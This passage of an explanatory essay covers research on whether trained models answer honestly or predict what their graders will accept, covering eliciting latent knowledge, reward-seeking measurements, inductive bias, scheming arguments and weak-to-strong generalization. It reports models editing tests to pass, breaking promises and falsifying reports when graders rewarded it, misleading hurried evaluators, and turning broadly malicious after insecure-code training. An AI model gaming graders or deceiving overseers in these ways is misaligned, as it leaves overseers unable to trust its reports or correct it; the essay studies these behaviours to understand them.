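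If the labels do not distinguish the two policies, training might still favor the honest one because it takes less computation. The predictor has already determined where the diamond is, so the translator only has to look this up, whereas the simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning from the footage. Developers could strengthen this advantage by penalizing reporters for the computation they use. But the advantage shrinks as the predictor's model of the world becomes more detailed. If that model tracks every atom, finding the diamond may take more computation than working out what a person would think.

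Developers could also penalize a reporter for answering late. The predictor works out the theft before it works out the footage that follows, so a reporter that needs the footage has to wait longer. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Rigging the camera settles what people will believe before it is settled whether the thief will go ahead. A reporter under pressure to answer early would do best to answer "in the room" at that point.

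Inconsistencies across many answers might also expose a human simulator, even if nobody knows the right answer in any single case. Suppose a harmless-looking action often corrupts the camera, but people don't know this. In scenarios with this action, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defense of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People assign 1% to each, so when the diamond looks safe, a simulated person finds the two explanations about equally likely.

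Across all these scenarios, the simulator assigns a probability of about 25% to tampering, about 25% to a safe diamond, and less than 1% to both together. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The translator's corresponding figures are 49%, 1% and about 0.5%, which are consistent with independence. A developer could penalize the simulator's pattern as suspicious. But a reporter could adjust its answers to pass this check, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to cheat always exists.

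Training may also favor the supervisor-predicting policy, because people make predictable mistakes and a model may already be good at predicting people, in which case it can reuse that ability. Arguments from simplicity and pretraining point in both directions and depend on the student's inductive bias. In 2021, Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that there is a training method that would work however the predictor reasons. For practical use, he and his colleagues suggested training several different reporters and raising an alarm if any reports tampering.

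### Two theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the informal argument into mathematics. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for decisions and rewards. Let Y be the right answer to a question, D the student's answer, and E the answer that the evaluator believes to be right. The evaluator can be a person or any other mechanism that grades answers. The reward is

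U = 1 if D = E, and U = 0 otherwise.

The right answer affects the reward only through the evaluator's beliefs. In this framework, a distribution is a set of circumstances in which the student might have to answer. Developers can train on only some of these circumstances. A student is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on every one.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest answers, which the student considers most probable. If a soccer referee trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time, some of the referee's honest calls will be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide for a student that is capable enough and observes enough to settle the question. For such a student, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones, as long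 as the evaluator can recognize the truth.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make what Friedl and colleagues call learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given everything the student observes,

the most probable value of E ≠ the most probable value of Y.

The theorem states that every robustly capable student is then an evaluation simulator, meaning a student whose policy is to predict the supervisor. The proof is that the student earns the reward by matching E, so its best answer is the most probable value of E, and this differs from what the student believes about Y.

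The condition does not depend on the evaluator's overall accuracy. The earlier reviewer, who writes "safe" on 90% of safe snippets and 60% of unsafe ones, is right 65% of the time when there are equal numbers of each, but the student still does best by always answering "safe". A reviewer with a flip rate of 0.4 on every snippet is right only 60% of the time, yet the student does best by answering honestly, because the right answer is always the more probable label.

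The theorem's implications for real training are limited because it applies to students that earn the highest possible reward, and real students fall short of that. If the evaluator makes a predictable mistake on one question in 10,000, an honest student loses at most 0.0001 of reward per question on average, and training might never correct such a small loss.

What the theorem implies also depends on where the student is robustly capable. A student that earned the highest training reward in all possible circumstances would have to match the evaluator in all of them. But training tests the student only on the training distributions, and the version of the theorem that Friedl and colleagues prove in detail assumes capability only there. A student could satisfy that assumption by reproducing the evaluator's predictable mistakes in training and still answer honestly everywhere else.

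Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but makes mistakes on at least one distribution outside it. For the code reviewer, this might be code that an attacker has written to hide its flaws. Under the theorem's definition, training is ambiguous between two goals if, on every training distribution, the policies that are best for one goal are also best for the other. Training is therefore ambiguous between "give the right answer" and "give the evaluator's answer", because this evaluator is always right in training.

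1. Consider a student that always aims to match the evaluator.
2. Because the evaluator is always right in training, this student earns the highest possible reward there.
3. If the training method is indifferent between students that earn the highest reward, it may output this one.
4. Outside training, where the evaluator makes mistakes, the student gives the evaluator's wrong answer even if it could work out the right one.

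### What "may output" means

The conclusion of Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the premise that training is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two students if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The premise can therefore hold even though any real training run starts from a particular model, uses particular data and ends with one particular student, and even though the procedure may strongly favor one kind of student over another.

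This makes the premise easier to accept and the conclusion weaker. Suppose a training method would produce an honest student in 999 runs out of 1,000, but the developers can't know this. The method still counts as indifferent, and the theorem still applies. It shows that the developers can't be certain of getting an honest student, but gives no estimate of how likely they are to get one.

An honest student and a student that predicts the supervisor's judgments both earn the highest reward in training, so a training method that favors neither could produce either one. Developers therefore can't be certain whether the student will be honest. Anyone who expects the supervisor-predicting policy needs a further reason, such as predictable mistakes in the labels or a student that is already good at predicting people.

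A student could also do perfectly in training by being honest about code and supervisor-predicting about everything else, or by answering honestly until some arbitrary date. Most such policies are so contrived that no realistic training method is likely to produce them, so a policy's fit to the training labels is weak evidence that a student will learn it. The supervisor-predicting policy deserves more attention because there are independent reasons to think a model might learn it.

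If developers cannot rule out any student with a perfect score, they cannot rule out a student that predicts the supervisor's judgments, because that student has a perfect score. The useful finding is that this remains true even when the labels are perfect. Friedl and colleagues limit their claim to training that relies on feedback about behavior. Developers could still rule the student out with a well-tested theory of inductive bias, or by inspecting the model's internal calculations. The theorem also doesn't apply if the evaluator makes no mistakes in any circumstances. A proof checker like Lean's comes close to this, but only when judging whether a proof establishes a formal statement.

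Some of the other assumptions make the problem easier than it may be in reality. Friedl and colleagues assume the student and the developers think in terms of the same variables, which removes the problem of translating between two sets of concepts. Theorem 5.1 also assumes the student's answers affect nothing except its reward. A deployed model breaks this assumption if answering "unsafe" can stop a software release.

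### Experiments that separate the policies

To find out which policy a model has learned, experimenters need cases where the two policies lead to different behavior, and a way to tell which policy each behavior reflects. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt with ordinary RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an output was correct, and compared these judgments with the known answers.

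After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programs. One would expect this when hurried evaluators make systematic errors.

The result does not show that the models knew their answers were wrong. A model that was honestly mistaken, but had learned to write more convincingly, could produce the same figures. Reinforcement learning can make a persuasive style more common even if the model does not predict anyone's judgment or have a better answer available. Wen and colleagues could measure the effect only because they had the right answers and could check cases that the hurried evaluators could not.

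*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at what a model's behavior depends on. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which that behavior depends on the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore led the models to believe that the grader and someone else wanted opposite things.

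Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained each model further on invented articles, memos and other documents, about 4,600 for each party. The documents described what the grader and the other party wanted but never showed an AI model acting on it, so the model could not simply copy an example. For instance, one copy of a model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python programming language, and that users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

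gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate when the preferences are reversed).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The other party is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users want the same thing. In preliminary experiments without an opposing party, the measurements did not show whom a model was trying to please.

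To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favored the grader.

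They then examined four successive checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Their behavior in conflicts between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed little, which suggests that the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

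In a further experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
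|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. In a second task, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

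Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding problems graded by tests. Both models had learned to pass by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. These models nearly meet the conditions of Theorem 5.1, since the grader made mistakes that a student could learn to exploit. The o3 results are harder to classify because the experiment can't separate two explanations. o3's graders may also have made exploitable mistakes, or o3 may have learned to track the grader because that works in many environments.

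These results bear on the premise of indifference. Theorem 5.2 does not determine which of several equally rewarded policies training will produce, and in this run training moved the model toward favoring the grader. But the evidence comes from one run of one model family, tested mostly on short programming tasks. The extra training on documents may also have changed more than the targeted beliefs. Biases in the documents could make a model appear to favor the grader more than it does, but they would not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also warn that the method may stop working if future models detect that someone has altered their beliefs.

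The experimenters could also observe every behavior in these experiments. They could see in the record whether the model had used the forbidden tool, and they knew what they had taught it about the grader. On the 20 uncheckable snippets, they could see each answer but could not tell whether it was right. If a model that sides with its grader believes a grader is involved, it would presumably answer such a question with whatever it expects the grader to accept. The experiments give little indication of what it would do if it believed no one was grading.

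## Inductive bias: how a model extends what it was taught

According to the third step of the argument, if the reviewer leaves the 20 uncheckable snippets blank, the student can learn about them from the reviewer only by extrapolating from the other 80. How well it extrapolates depends on its inductive bias, which that step doesn't cover.

### A learner with no bias

Suppose the reviewer correctly labels the first three of four snippets "unsafe". Most people would guess that the fourth is unsafe too. Whether that guess is reasonable depends on what they assumed before seeing any labels.

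There are 2^4, or 16, ways to divide four snippets into safe and unsafe. Suppose all 16 were equally likely beforehand. The three labels rule out 14 of them and leave two, one in which the fourth snippet is safe and one in which it is unsafe. Those two started out equally likely and fit the labels equally well, so they are still equally likely, and the student has learned nothing from the labels about the fourth snippet.

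The same calculation applies to 80 labeled snippets and 20 unlabeled ones. Whatever the student answers on the 20, it will get 10 right on average. A learner that follows the pattern in the labels does no better than one that does the opposite. David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, known as no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s.

A different assumption would spread only half of the probability equally over the 16 possibilities and split the other half equally between "all four are safe" and "all four are unsafe", perhaps because one programmer wrote them all. Before any labels, "all four are unsafe" would then have a probability of 1/32 + 1/4, or 9/32, while "only the fourth is safe" would have 1/32. After the same three labels, the fourth snippet would have a 90% probability of being unsafe.

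Treating every labeling as equally likely means assuming that the world almost certainly has no patterns. There are 2^100 ways to label 100 snippets, but fewer than 2^50 computer programs shorter than 50 bits. So fewer than one labeling in 10^15 can be produced by a program less than half as long as the list of labels. Real code does have patterns, since dangerous snippets have a lot in common with one another. The theorems are therefore no reason to expect a real student to fail on cases that can't be checked. But they do imply that if it succeeds there, its assumptions happened to suit those cases, and labels on other cases can't confirm that they do.

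### What ties cases together

A model uses the same weights for every case, so training on one snippet changes its answers on others. For example, a tiny student model might take three features of a snippet as input: whether it downloads a file, whether it runs a file, and whether it has a comment. The student adds up the weights of the features that are present, and the function σ turns this score into a probability that the snippet is unsafe. All the weights start at zero, so every snippet starts with a 50% probability of being unsafe.

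The reviewer then labels snippet A, which downloads and runs a file, "unsafe". One training step changes the score of any other snippet B as follows, with "unsafe" counting as 1:

change in B's score = (learning rate) × (label of A − prediction for A) × (number of features A and B share).

With a learning rate of 0.5, each shared feature adds 0.25. A snippet that downloads a file, runs it and has a comment shares two features with A, so its probability of being unsafe rises from 50% to 62%. A snippet with only a comment stays at 50%. Nearly the same formula holds for a small step in a large network, with a measure of how similarly the two cases depend on the weights in place of the number of shared features.

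Networks also tend to learn simple functions, partly because more settings of the weights produce them than produce complex ones. In a toy model with ten on-off switches in place of weights, a simple rule might need three switches in particular positions and work however the other seven are set, so 2^7, or 128, settings produce it. A rule with many exceptions might need all ten in particular positions, so only one setting produces it. If both rules fit the labels and training chose at random among the settings that fit, it would find the simple rule 128 times as often. Real training doesn't choose at random, but this imbalance is one common explanation of why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new cases.

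What counts as simple depends on what the model has already learned. A network with random weights would have to build the concept of a security flaw from the reviewer's labels alone. A pretrained model was trained on a lot of text about security flaws, so the labels may only need to identify which of its existing concepts matches the reviewer's. If it has 1,000 candidate concepts and each label rules out half of those that remain, about ten labels will leave one.

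This is why a few labels can have wide effects. But if "safe to run" and "looks safe to a reviewer" are both among the 1,000 concepts and agree on every snippet that can be checked, more labels won't distinguish them, and which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias.

### Same labels, different students

Experimenters can observe this effect of inductive bias by training several models on identical labels and testing them on cases where the labels do not determine the answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues did this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), using systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out cases from the same source as the training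 data.

Their main experiment trained models that differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details of training such as the initial weights. They kept the models that matched on ordinary held-out tests and gave them stress tests, which measure specific behaviors that the ordinary tests miss. Some stress tests compared performance across groups of people, some used data that differed from the training data in a known way, and some changed a single input to see whether the model's output changed when it shouldn't. In every application, models that had matched on the ordinary test behaved differently on the stress tests.

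The variation between seeds matters more than the failures, because models can also fail when the training data rewards the wrong thing. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks predicted the labels, so any well-trained model would tend to use them and fail in the same way when they were absent. But if models trained on the same data fail in different ways, the data must not have fully determined their behavior. Here the differences came from the random seed, which contains no information about the right answers.

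D'Amour and colleagues also concluded that if many models fit the labels equally well and some of them behave as intended, a developer who knows how to steer training toward those models can do so without losing accuracy on the ordinary test. But it is difficult to know which models to steer toward, and their stress tests relied on experimenters who knew what the model should do.

Their models were older and mostly narrower than today's assistants, but a small experiment from October 2026 had a similar result with a chat model. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO on 2,400 prompts, most of them about the model itself. After each answer, Zhong had the model choose its own reward from 0 to 9, without giving it any criteria. Zhong ran this 60 times, with 30 random seeds for each of two wordings of the reward request. Every run used the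 same prompts in the same order.

Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. Afterward, the 60 versions had noticeably different personalities. Some described human-like feelings, one talked like a party loyalist, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and one awarded its own essays full marks. The model had rating habits from the start, so the rewards were not pure noise. But no outside judgment kept the runs similar, so small early differences could grow. Zhong calls the experiment a toy project. Many of the trained models also answered "yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims about feelings hard to interpret.

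### Truth and more noticeable features

Besides making results unpredictable, inductive bias can push many different methods toward the same wrong answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting true answers out of a model when nobody can label the cases of interest. Some methods train on an easier task that people can label, while others use no labels and look for answers that are consistent with one another.

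Contrast-consistent search, a well-known method of the second kind, can find features other than truth. It presents each question to the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". It then trains a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's internal activity, to give the two versions confident and opposite scores. A probe that detects truth does this because exactly one of the two answers is right. If the prompt also mentions that someone agrees with a proposed solution, a probe that detects whether an answer matches that person's opinion does so too. Both probes have a low loss, so which one training finds depends on which feature stands out more in the model's internal activity.

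Canavan and colleagues first tried this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B. Each problem came with a right solution and a wrong one. They picked one at random and gave it an irrelevant feature. When the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and writing the solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2.

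They then used LIAR, a collection of political claims with unrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, all the methods mostly tracked it. When the prompt asked whether the claims were true, every method except certain combinations of probes still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones. Results were similar on comments from news sites. When asked to identify sexually explicit comments, all the methods but one tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

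One weakness of the salience explanation is that Canavan and colleagues did not measure beforehand how salient each feature was to the model. They inferred it from which feature the methods followed. Their results show that the methods often find something other than truth, but a developer could not use those results to predict which feature a new model will follow in a new domain.

Another experiment by Canavan and colleagues resembles the code reviewer's problem more closely. The models had to rank sequences of computer commands by how likely they were to be malicious, after training on commands that were all or nearly all safe. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen safe sequence would rank as safer than a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing would give 0.5. With so few malicious examples, no method that learned from the commands scored above 0.75. The best result, 0.87,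 came from a probe trained only to recognize whether statements comparing two numbers were true.

So labels on trivial arithmetic carried over to judging malicious code, which is the kind of extrapolation optimists hope for. But the procedure scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B and only 0.67 with the 8B model. Presumably the larger model represented truth more similarly across number comparisons and malicious code. The study also left out methods that fine-tune the whole model, including the weak-to-strong methods that sometimes produce students better than their supervisors.

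Salient features matter for goals as well as for judgments. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents through more than 100 different sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how the agents' goals generalized.

### Counting the ways to be wrong

When the labels leave several behaviors open, counting those behaviors may be a poor way to predict which one the student will learn. By that method, a student that fits the other 80 labels will probably answer the 20 snippets badly, because there are far more ways to answer them badly than well. Some alignment researchers have argued similarly about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. They reason that many goals would give a model a reason to scheme and only a few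 would make it do what its developers want, so training might be more likely to produce a schemer.

In a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that this reasoning would also prove that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose the reviewer can judge the 20 snippets but has set them aside for a test. Of the 1,048,576 possible answer patterns, only 211, or about 0.02%, contain two mistakes or fewer. Judging by the count alone, a student should almost never do that well, however good its training. Yet networks often do, even though countless overfitted solutions match their training labels equally well. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting possibilities is worthless unless we know how much weight training gives to each.

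Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that they had criticized the wrong count. He argued that one should count settings of the weights, or equivalently favor simple functions, rather than treat every pattern of behavior as equally likely. In the example with ten switches, the simple rule then counts 128 times as much as the complicated one. On this count, overfitted solutions are rare and networks should generalize, so the fact that they do is no objection to the argument. But the argument becomes harder to make, because it has to show that scheming, or predicting the supervisor's judgments, takes up more of a large model's possible settings than honesty does, and nobody knows how to measure that.

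Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 report on scheming was one of the essay's targets, had put most weight on a looser version of the argument. He argued that if many kinds of schemer would do well in training, scheming deserves substantial probability until there is evidence against it. This version doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely, but it still requires a judgment about how much probability is substantial.

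The comparison with overfitting is also limited because a held-out test catches a student that has memorized its labels, but not one that predicts the reviewer's judgments. A student that predicts these judgments has learned a real pattern, as an honest student has, and either pattern may be simple for a model trained on a lot of text about people. The success of neural networks is therefore good evidence that training avoids patternless solutions, but poor evidence about which of two patterned solutions it will produce.

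Belrose and Pope were therefore right that the number of bad solutions doesn't make a bad outcome likely. For the same reason, we can't infer that a good outcome is likely on cases that no held-out test can cover just because networks usually generalize well. Predicting what happens in those cases requires a theory of what training favors. Researchers have proposed two, which make rather different predictions.

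### Characters learned in pretraining

To predict the next words of a story or a forum discussion, a model has to represent what the people in it believe and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the view that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a training example affects more than the task it covers, because it is evidence about what kind of character would give that answer, and the model becomes more like that character in general.

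The main evidence is a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Experimenters trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. A model could fit the training data either by learning the narrow habit of writing insecure code or by becoming more malicious in general. The labels all concerned code, so they could not distinguish between these solutions, yet some of the trained models behaved as if they had learned the broader one.

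According to the persona selection model, this happens because someone who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious. The same account explains why changing the training prompts can prevent the effect. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the AI model writes the same code but doesn't become broadly misaligned. Writing bad code on request suggests an obedient assistant rather than a malicious one. This technique, called inoculation prompting, shows that nearly identical training outputs can generalize in different ways.

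Evidence from the models' internal activity also supports this. Researchers studying GPT-4o found a pattern of activity that became stronger in emergently misaligned versions, and they could increase or reduce the bad behavior by manipulating it. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text, so the later training had apparently strengthened something the model had already learned.

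The broad effect may be less stable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, mostly because of differences in response length. After the experimenters evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, further training could repeatedly switch the models between good and bad behavior. If training had simply selected a malicious character, response length should not have mattered so much. Some of what looks like a change of character may be a reaction to surface features, as in the experiments of Canavan and colleagues.

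Marks and colleagues give two reasons why training might adapt an existing character instead of creating something new. First, developers mostly reward an assistant for behavior that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show, so adapting an existing character is a simple way to fit the labels. Second, Marks and colleagues expect that training tends to reuse working parts, as evolution did when it adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates.

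A strong form of the view treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, in which each training example shifts probability toward the characters who would have produced it. Suppose a model starts with a 95% probability that the Assistant says what it believes and a 5% probability that it says what its listener wants to hear. Any number of correct labels that both characters would have given would not change these probabilities. But suppose the reviewer misses a flaw and labels a snippet "safe". If the honest character sees the flaw and would give that label 1% of the time, while the other character would give it 99% of the time, the probability that the Assistant is honest falls to 16%.

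In this simple model, pretraining can make honesty the likely outcome even when the labels don't distinguish it from predicting the supervisor. A single predictable mistake can then reverse the odds. Marks and colleagues think the strong form goes too far, so these numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates for a real model. But the calculation shows why someone could accept the persona selection model and still worry about systematic errors. Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to warn against training a model to claim that it doesn't know its instructions when it does know them and has only been told to keep them secret, because that answer may satisfy the supervisor but suggests a character who is willing to lie.

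It is uncertain how much of a model's behavior its character explains. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which a user's message offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means a harmless probability question, and tails means planning the poisoning of a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model continues the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model underlying Sonnet 4.5 usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

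Post-training had mainly targeted the Assistant's own replies, but it also affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. This could mean that the Assistant's preferences influence everything the model writes, or that something other than the Assistant is acting on those preferences. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations are enough to decide between these explanations.

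They also expect the case for reusing characters to weaken if developers greatly expand post-training, since more training gives a model more opportunity to learn new behavior from scratch. Post-training grew a lot in 2025, but in their experience, their proposed model of behavior predicted no worse at the end of that year than at the beginning.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

The second theory starts from what reinforcement learning rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during training. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

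The basic mechanism resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how common a trait is in a population. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose 10% of a student's attempts include a neat comment. Attempts with a comment earn an average reward of 0.8 and the others 0.6, so the overall average is 0.62. If each attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the covariance between having a comment and reward is 0.018, and the share of attempts with comments rises by 0.018 / 0.62, from 10% to about 12.9%. The comments only have to occur more often in attempts that earn higher reward, even if they don't cause it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* followed a constructed trait through repeated GRPO updates and found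 that the equation tracked it very well. Traits spread when they went with higher reward and declined when they went with lower reward. A trait that no attempt displayed could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

Reward-seeking can spread in the same way. *Physics of RL* builds a toy model in which some of a student's attempts include reasoning about the grader and the rest rely on skills specific to the task. If p is the share of attempts that reason about the grader, a basic version is

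rate of change of the log-odds of p = (learning rate) × p(1 − p) × (success rate with such reasoning − success rate without it).

Suppose p is 1%, and reasoning about the grader raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. The right-hand side is then only about 0.002 times the learning rate, because so few attempts use this reasoning. Meanwhile, the other 99% of attempts train the student's ordinary skills. If those skills reach the same success rate before p has grown much, reasoning about the grader no longer has an advantage and stops spreading.

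Training in more varied environments can favor reasoning about the grader over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of training equally among 101 environments, each with its own tricks that are useless elsewhere. Each trick then gets about 1% of the practice. But if reasoning about the grader carries over, so that each environment gets a tenth of the benefit of training in every other one, then the effective practice for that reasoning in each environment is (1 + 100 × 0.1) / 101, or about 11% of the total. In simulations, *Physics of RL* found that a student that rarely reasoned about its grader at the start could still end up doing so habitually if the training included enough different environments.

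The conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold. The post lists several unrealistic ones, such as that getting better at a task does not improve the attempts that reason about the grader. It also assumes that such reasoning gives an advantage on average. One reader pointed out that arithmetic is also useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of the ability to tell whether code is safe. Where graders are accurate, varied training should favor real competence, and thinking about the grader adds effort but little benefit. Such thinking helps most where graders make mistakes that a student can predict.

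Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that all produce whatever behavior training reinforces. According to the post, it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because techniques such as inoculation prompting can let a model with the intended motivations earn nearly as much reward.

The two theories can be combined. Selection can only increase traits a student already shows, and pretraining largely determines those traits. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning affect the result, and describes a rich-get-richer pattern. A model that begins with a strongly honest character might therefore keep it through a lot of further training. Marks and colleagues also consider an intermediate possibility, in which a model learns to switch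 to whichever character will earn the most reward. Each reply would sound like a recognizable person, even though no single character was trying to please the grader.

The theories still give different reasons to trust or distrust the student's answer on one of the 20 uncheckable snippets. If the persona selection model is right, the answer depends on what sort of assistant the labels on the other 80 suggest. If training has produced a reward-seeker, the answer depends on what the student thinks a grader would accept.

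Experiments so far have given mixed results on how often reinforcement learning leads to the second outcome. Højmark and colleagues found that later checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This was a small replication, done during a training course, on a different model with different training, so it can't show that the o3 result was wrong. But it suggests that reinforcement learning with automatic checks doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

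## When weak supervision carries over to cases the supervisor cannot judge

Students often outperform the supervisors who labeled their training data, so they must be right on some cases where their supervisors would be wrong. The argument's third step allows for this, since labels on some cases can affect a student's answers on others through extrapolation. But if extrapolation usually led to right answers, it would matter much less that supervisors can't judge everything.

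### How much of the gap students recover

Burns and colleagues scored each student by the share it recovered of the gap between its supervisor and a copy of the student trained on right answers. In one of their smaller experiments, an old image classifier called AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs. AlexNet is right 56.6% of the time. The student was a simple classifier built on DINO, a stronger vision model. It was right 64.2% of the time after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% of the time after training on correct ones, so

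performance gap recovered = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 0.42.

DINO had learned from unlabeled images alone, so the result makes it less likely that students outperform their supervisors only because the tasks appeared in their pretraining.

In the main experiments, with language models, the results differed a lot between tasks.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the student gets larger |
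|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 0.4 when supervisor and student are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which responses people prefer | Usually about 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | Changes little |

The worst results came from predicting people's preferences, which is the task closest to how developers train assistants.

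Burns and colleagues could often do better on the language datasets by giving some weight to the student's own answers. They replaced each label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's current answer, rounded to yes or no.

Suppose the supervisor assigns 70% probability to "safe" but the student favors "unsafe". With α at 0.75, the target for "safe" is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or about 18%, so training now pushes the student toward "unsafe". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median share recovered from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It makes training depend more on the student's inductive bias, so it should help only where the student already favors the correct answer. On chess, a chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next larger one, worked better.

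Later work has reproduced the basic effect more reliably than the improvements. The research group EleutherAI used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve. Most of the modifications the group tried did not help. Adding the student's own answers to the training target gave better results on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was too small to rule out chance.

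*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger gain on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 0.97. The agents never saw the right labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against those labels, which a developer can't do when the supervisor can't judge the cases.

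The agents' best method also transferred to mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

### What the student could do before training

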